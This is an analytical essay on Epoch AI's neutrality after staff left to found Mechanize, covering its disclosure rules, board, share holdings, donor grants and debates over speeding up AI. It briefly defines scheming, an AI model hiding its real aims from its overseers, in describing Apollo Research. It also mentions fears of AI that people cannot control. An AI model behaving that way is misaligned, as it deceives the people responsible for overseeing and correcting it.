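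Sevilla said that supporting faster AI for his family's sake didn't mean he worked at Epoch for selfish reasons. He had turned down opportunities at major AI companies because he thought his work at Epoch did more good. When one commenter mistakenly thought he was joining Mechanize, he replied that he was staying as Epoch's director, and the commenter apologised.

He also said he wouldn't accept a 100-year delay to reduce the risk of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%, because almost everyone he knew would be dead by then. He would seriously consider it if the risk fell a hundredfold, but he didn't think anyone faced such a choice.

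Two people could agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree about whether to speed it up, if they give different weight to future generations. A rough calculation for a ten-year delay illustrates this. Around 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die during the delay, equal to about 7% of the people now alive. Suppose that AI would have saved all of them, but that a bad outcome would kill everyone. Someone who cares only about people alive today should then accept the delay if it cuts the risk of a bad outcome by more than about 7 percentage points, for example from 15% to below 8%. Someone who also cares about future generations should accept it for a much smaller reduction. These assumptions are crude, and Sevilla's 15% includes outcomes much less bad than extinction.

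In a later LessWrong discussion, one critic read these statements as showing that concern about extinction and similar dangers wasn't a main reason for Sevilla's work. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that people can care about several things at once, and thought Sevilla did want to reduce such risks. Another commenter suggested that Sevilla simply thinks it is good for people to understand AI and has no detailed plan for how this would reduce any particular risk. This last reading fits his public explanations best, because he has consistently defended Epoch's work as useful to people with different beliefs.

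### Can readers still trust the data?

Dyos reports that some X users questioned Epoch's integrity after the launch. Epoch had shared the announcement and wished the founders luck, which some critics saw as an endorsement. Employers often send such messages when staff leave, but this one was careless for an organisation that wanted people on every side to trust it.

Epoch's best defence is that readers can test much of its work. They can recalculate a trend from the public database or change the assumptions in GATE, the economic model that the founders helped build. Epoch has also published work that doesn't suit companies betting on rapid automation, such as the essay in its September 2025 newsletter predicting that growth in compute would slow.

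Readers can't check everything this way, least of all the estimates for secretive companies. An argument can also be sound even when its authors have an interest that readers should know about. Erdil and Barnett argued for broad automation in Epoch's newsletter only a month before Mechanize launched. If they were already planning the company, they should have told readers. Epoch AI's promise to disclose industry sponsorship and data access doesn't cover an employee's plan to start a company.

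Another critic asked whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks. This is an ordinary conflict-of-interest question, since Besiroglu and Erdil were still at Epoch when they announced a company that might want Epoch's products. Barnett said Mechanize didn't plan to make meaningful use of such work, which makes a hidden subsidy from Epoch less likely, but outsiders can't verify his statement.

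### Harm to workers, and danger from AI

Many people outside the AI safety community objected to Mechanize's goal of replacing human workers. Dyos writes that economists and policy experts have warned that startups replacing workers could cause devastating mass unemployment. TechCrunch asked whether wealth would go to whoever owned the AI agents, according to Slashdot's *Famed AI Researcher Launches Controversial Startup to Replace All Human Workers Everywhere* (2025).

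Besiroglu replied with the founders' argument for explosive growth. According to Slashdot, TechCrunch thought he might be right if each worker had a team of agents to help them produce more. But those agents would assist workers, whereas Mechanize aims to automate all work.

The founders expected most people to live on income other than wages, such as investments, but one forum user thought that even property might not protect them. Today, trading with people is often more profitable than robbing them because their work is valuable. If their work becomes worthless but they still own land and shares, whoever controls the AI has less reason to trade with them and more reason to take their property. Governments and courts could prevent this, but only if they still answer to people who no longer contribute to production.

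This is close to Sevilla's worry about concentration of power and gradual disempowerment, which full automation would make more likely. He hoped to reduce the danger by having many developers build AI and letting society adopt it gradually. Gradual adoption seems hard to reconcile with trying to automate everything as soon as possible.

Other critics feared that Mechanize would help create AI that people couldn't control. One of its investors replied on the forum that he was far more worried about "geniuses in a data center" than about economically useful AI. Another user pointed out that better training environments could help produce both. The objection looks stronger now that Mechanize specialises in programming, because AI developers use coding agents in their own research. But the company has tried to hire a researcher to build tests for misaligned behaviour.

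Some people thought the reaction was out of proportion, since startups with enormous ambitions usually fail. Mechanize is small, though its influence could be larger if developers copied its methods. But the founders can't comfortably use this defence, because a company likely to have almost no effect is also unlikely to bring the abundance they promise.

### Broken obligations or a disagreement about risk?

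One forum user observed that people who want to slow AI down can betray a community too. If three employees had left Epoch to campaign for a pause in AI development, a complaint about a broken obligation should apply to them as well. The table tests each objection against this hypothetical case.

| Objection | Would it apply to a pause campaign? | What would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The founders took private work or used paid time | Yes | Dated files, messages or an account from a colleague |
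| Epoch misled its donors | Yes | A broken promise or grant condition |
| The founders misused knowledge that others had shared | Yes, if they broke a confidence | The information, and the terms on which they received it |
| Epoch's research isn't impartial | Yes | Undisclosed interests, or errors that favoured the new venture |
| Mechanize will harm workers or hasten dangerous AI | No | Evidence about the effects of automation and AI |

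The first two objections accuse someone of breaking an obligation, and the public evidence doesn't establish either accusation. The objection about shared knowledge would be the same kind of accusation if someone identified a broken confidence. Without one, it is a proposal for a new rule, and critics can't fairly accuse the founders of breaking a rule nobody had agreed to. The worry about impartiality is mainly about conflicts of interest, and readers have good reason to want fuller disclosure even if nobody distorted a result.

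The last objection is about whether faster automation is good for the world, and it seems to lie behind much of the anger over trust. When a commenter asked the critic who had written about the "commons" exactly how the founders had misused what they knew, the critic replied that they were "recklessly accelerating AI".

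## How did Epoch respond, and what has changed since?

Epoch's first reaction to the launch of Mechanize was informal. It wished the founders luck, and a director there joked on X, "Yay just what I wanted for my bday: a comms crisis," according to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*. Sevilla defended his personal views online, but the fuller answer came seven weeks after the launch, on 5 June 2025, when Epoch AI published his essay *What is Epoch?*

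Sevilla presented the essay as an answer to a question people often asked him, and he named Mechanize only once. He compared Epoch with Our World in Data, the AI Index and the testing company Artificial Analysis, but thought none of them was a close match. He then said that Epoch is not an AI development company, a policy think tank or a company incubator.

### What Sevilla ruled out

The claim that Epoch isn't an AI development company means only that its projects don't aim to speed up AI progress. Sevilla accepted that many of them "may help advance the state of the art", and gave as examples FrontierMath, research on scaling laws, and the study of what might stop developers from scaling. He wrote that Epoch would continue with projects that "advance (or slow down) AI" as long as their main purpose was public understanding. In 2022 he had argued that talk about scaling was unlikely to make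 big companies invest much more, but by 2025 Epoch openly accepted that some of its work might speed AI up.

Epoch also declines to recommend policies. It might calculate how many developers a compute threshold would cover and point out that a regulator who wants to keep that number small will have to raise the threshold. American law already limits lobbying by charities like Epoch, but Epoch goes further and takes no side. Epoch AI's *For press* describes the organization as a "nonadvocacy research nonprofit".

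A correct calculation can still favour one side, because someone chooses what to calculate. Epoch handled this well in its 2025 study of thresholds by including algorithmic progress, which is a reason not to raise the thresholds. Personal opinions are harder to separate from Epoch's work. Epoch encourages staff to share theirs, and Sevilla had publicly opposed export controls weeks before the essay. Readers who know this may suspect that his view influences Epoch's research on Chinese chips, even if it doesn't.

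Sevilla compared Mechanize with Apollo Research to show that Epoch isn't a company incubator. Marius Hobbhahn, another Epoch co-founder, left to start Apollo, a safety organisation that studies scheming, in which an AI model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had reached very different conclusions about how to respond to AI. Sevilla thought it natural for such people to work at Epoch while their plans fitted its mission, and to leave when they no longer did.

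The comparison is good evidence that Epoch doesn't push its staff towards speeding AI up. It doesn't address objections to how the Mechanize founders left, because the essay contains no rule about when an employee who is planning a company must tell Epoch or stop working on related research. Sevilla also counted four people, Besiroglu and three others, who had left to create Mechanize, although only three founders announced the launch. Four departures were a big loss for an organisation that reported 21 full-time staff in 2025.

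Sevilla added that if staff wanted to make money from work they had done at Epoch, Epoch might negotiate a deal "at a fair price". This situation could easily have arisen with Mechanize, because Epoch had already piloted benchmarks for software engineering and remote work, the kinds of job Mechanize planned to simulate. A fair price would stop donors from subsidising a private company, but it wouldn't satisfy a donor who didn't want anyone to use the work for automation.

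It is also hard to judge a fair price for a benchmark that nobody else has tried to buy, especially if the buyer is a co-founder and the sellers are former colleagues. An outside valuation would help. There is no public sign that Epoch made such a deal with Mechanize, which isn't on its client list. But Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, and it might not count a sale of old work as an engagement.

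### Neutral aims and uneven effects

Epoch AI now describes its approach as "neutral to any specific agenda", but work done with neutral aims can still have effects that aren't neutral. For example, Epoch says that it and METR have been developing a benchmark in which an AI system has to build complete software projects. Mechanize's replication training gives models a similar task. Sevilla's test of purpose separates the two, because Epoch wants to measure how well models can do the task and Mechanize wants to make them better at it. But a developer who used Epoch's benchmark to choose between training methods would also end up with a better model.

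The test of purpose is also weaker than Epoch's 2022 publication policy, under which staff held back work they concluded would do more harm than good. The 2022 policy could have stopped a paper that would teach the public a little and help AI developers a lot. Under the 2025 wording, Epoch could publish that paper as long as the staff's main purpose was to inform people.

Epoch can't easily fix this by bringing back the old rule. Its critics worry most about faster AI development, but Epoch could count that as a harm only if its staff agreed that it is one, and Epoch takes no position on the question. It could still weigh harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

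Clients may also influence the mix of projects Epoch takes on. Of the 13 clients on its list in November 2026, four are leading AI developers and none campaigns for slower development. Developers have a commercial reason to pay for benchmarks, while few organisations have both the money and a reason to commission research that would slow AI down. Epoch would therefore probably receive more proposals for work that developers want than for research that would slow AI down, even if it judged every proposal by the same standard.

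### Does better information lead to better decisions?

Sevilla's main defence is that people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average. This is convincing for one person acting alone, because someone who gets accurate information for free and can ignore it has no reason to expect it to make their decisions worse.

The argument is weaker when people compete. Two AI developers might each believe they are a year ahead and therefore take their time over safety tests. If an accurate index then shows that they are level, each has a reason to hurry, and both may release models they haven't tested properly. Each company would have made a better decision for itself, but everyone else would be worse off. The same index might also show a government that several companies are close to a dangerous capability, and lead it to prepare sooner.

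One way to compare these effects is to measure them in time:

extra time to prepare = how much earlier preparation starts − how much earlier AI arrives

Suppose publicity makes AI arrive three weeks sooner, roughly the effect of a one-off 10% increase in training compute. A government that starts preparing nine weeks sooner because of the data still gains six weeks, while one that does nothing loses three. Sevilla's argument therefore depends on whether officials and safety researchers, and not just investors and developers, act on the data and use the time well.

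### The board and the choice of clients

Epoch left its fiscal sponsor in early 2025, probably before Mechanize launched, so the move wasn't a response to the criticism, but it gave Epoch its own board, which can question or replace the director. In January 2026 the members were Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra, Maria de la Lama and Sevilla himself.

Davidson and Cotra are both known for forecasts of advanced AI that they made while working at Open Philanthropy. They know the subject well, but they also have a history with Epoch's largest donor. Sevilla sits on the board himself, as directors of American nonprofits often do, so the other three members would have to handle any conflict of interest involving him.

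On its funding page, Epoch AI gives six questions it asks before accepting work:

- Does the partner make important decisions about AI?
- Will the project deepen Epoch's understanding of AI?
- Can Epoch publish the results?
- Will Epoch have full editorial independence over what it publishes?
- Can Epoch learn from the partner?
- Is the price at least as high as an industry consultant's?

The question about editorial independence, which Epoch added after June 2025, protects readers from a client who wants to change a result, but it doesn't limit what a client does with the work. Even a study of automation commissioned by Mechanize could meet all six of Epoch's criteria for accepting projects, if Mechanize paid the full price and let Epoch publish whatever it found. Accepting it would be consistent with neutrality, though it would probably anger the people who objected to Mechanize.

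The funding page also lists donations of $70,000 or more, most with the amount and month. In response to the FrontierMath dispute, Epoch has promised to disclose industry sponsorship and access to data.

### Shares in AI and chip companies

Epoch says it holds AI and semiconductor shares because any gains would give it more money "in scenarios when our work matters most". Suppose it held $2 million of these shares. If AI boomed and the shares tripled, Epoch would have an extra $4 million when demand for its data was high and AI researchers were expensive to hire. If AI disappointed and the shares halved, it would lose $1 million when fewer people needed its work.

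The shares also give Epoch a weak reason to encourage optimism about AI. If a report raised their price by 1%, Epoch would gain $20,000, which is trivial compared with the $5 million it spent in 2025. A bigger concern is that staff see Epoch's estimates of chip sales before anyone else and could in principle buy or sell shares before publishing them, though there is no evidence that they have.

Epoch has changed how it presents the policy. It used to disclose the shares on its funding page under the heading "Conflict of Interest". It now discloses them there under the question "Do you invest in AI?" and adds that they are part of a diversified portfolio.

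Other organisations that cover AI have published stricter rules. Transformer, an AI news site, doesn't let its staff own AI-related funds or shares in companies it covers, though they may own broader index funds, according to its *Editorial standards and ethics*. SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry, restricts trading in AI and semiconductor securities and monitors its staff's personal accounts, according to its *Compliance Policies*. These rules cover employees' personal investments, which Epoch's funding page doesn't mention.

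Critics who accept that Epoch can be neutral could still ask it to publish:

- the value of its AI and chip shares, and a rule against trading on estimates before their release
- a rule for employees who are planning a company, including which research they must leave to colleagues
- the terms of any deal to sell Epoch's work to former staff
- how much it earns from each AI developer
- whether staff can still stop a publication because of the harm it might do, and who decides if they disagree

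A rule for employees who are planning to start a company would have covered Erdil and Barnett, who argued for broad automation in Epoch's newsletter in early 2025, a month before launching Mechanize. Transformer has a similar rule that bars reporters with a significant financial conflict from covering the company concerned, and it discloses the conflict if they write about the wider industry.

Epoch may also need to disclose ties to people who have already left. In January 2026 it was seeking funding for a study of training data that would include the supply and cost of reinforcement-learning environments, the product Mechanize sells. If Epoch does the study, readers will want to know whether anyone involved has a stake in Mechanize.

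### What donors did

The table shows each listed grant from Epoch's main donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

| Date on Epoch's list | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | Coefficient Giving | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | Coefficient Giving | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
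| April 2023 | Coefficient Giving | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | Coefficient Giving | $4,132,488 | General support over two years |
| March 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $2,740,000 | Public data-centre tracker |
| May 2026 | SFF | $195,000 | General support |
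| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $600,000 | Compute budget |
| October 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $22,732,096 | General support |
| October 2026 | SFF | $451,000 | General support |

Epoch can decide how to spend general support, so a general grant shows more trust in the organisation than a project grant does. Open Philanthropy also explained what its early grants supported. It described the $6.9 million grant of 2023 in much the same terms as its other general support, and its *Epoch AI Worldview Investigations* places the smaller grant from that year in the same programme on AI risk.

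The $70,000 for FrontierMath was for a planned tournament in which human mathematicians would try some of the problems, so that people could compare models' scores with human scores (Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*). Epoch's list gives no specific purpose for the two largest grants, from April 2025 and October 2026.

The dates don't support reading the $8.5 million grant as a judgment on Mechanize. Funders usually take weeks or months to assess a grant of this size, so Coefficient Giving may have decided before the launch even if it paid afterwards. The month on Epoch's list may also be unreliable. Epoch dates the $4.1 million grant to April 2024, but Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of Coefficient Giving's grants, dates it to February 2025. Given that ten-month difference, Epoch's date of April 2025 for the $8.5 million grant doesn't establish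 whether it came before or after the launch.

The October 2026 grant is clearer evidence, because it came 18 months after the launch. In January 2026 Epoch had said it was trying to raise $3 million and could make good use of another $10 million. Coefficient Giving's grants that year came to $26.1 million, twice the two sums combined. The October grant alone would last about four and a half years at Epoch's 2025 rate of spending, or about a year and a half if spending kept growing 70% a year, as it did in 2025. The grant came without a stated reason, so it shows that Coefficient Giving still wanted Epoch's research, but it doesn't show what Coefficient Giving thought of the neutrality policy.

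The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made two grants to Epoch in 2026, totaling $646,000. It planned to distribute $20–40 million in that year's round, paid for by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has long supported work on extinction risk from AI. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* says its main track aims to support values essential to humanity's "survival and flourishing", but that aim applies to the whole track and doesn't explain why SFF chose Epoch. Tallinn had given Epoch $600,000 in January 2025, before the Mechanize dispute. If both 2026 grants used his money, his support stayed about the same after the dispute.

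Three other people (Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Likith Govindaiah) donated before the launch and don't appear on the list again. Each had made only one listed gift, and Epoch leaves out donations below $70,000, so their later absence isn't evidence that they withdrew their support.

Coefficient Giving has provided about 96% of the donations whose amounts Epoch lists. Epoch could probably lose any one AI company as a client and continue much as before, but without this donor it would have to shrink drastically or find tens of millions of dollars elsewhere. Coefficient Giving funds Epoch as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI, so people who think those risks are exaggerated have their own reason to question Epoch's independence. Epoch's neutrality would be easier to believe if it had more large donors with different views of AI.
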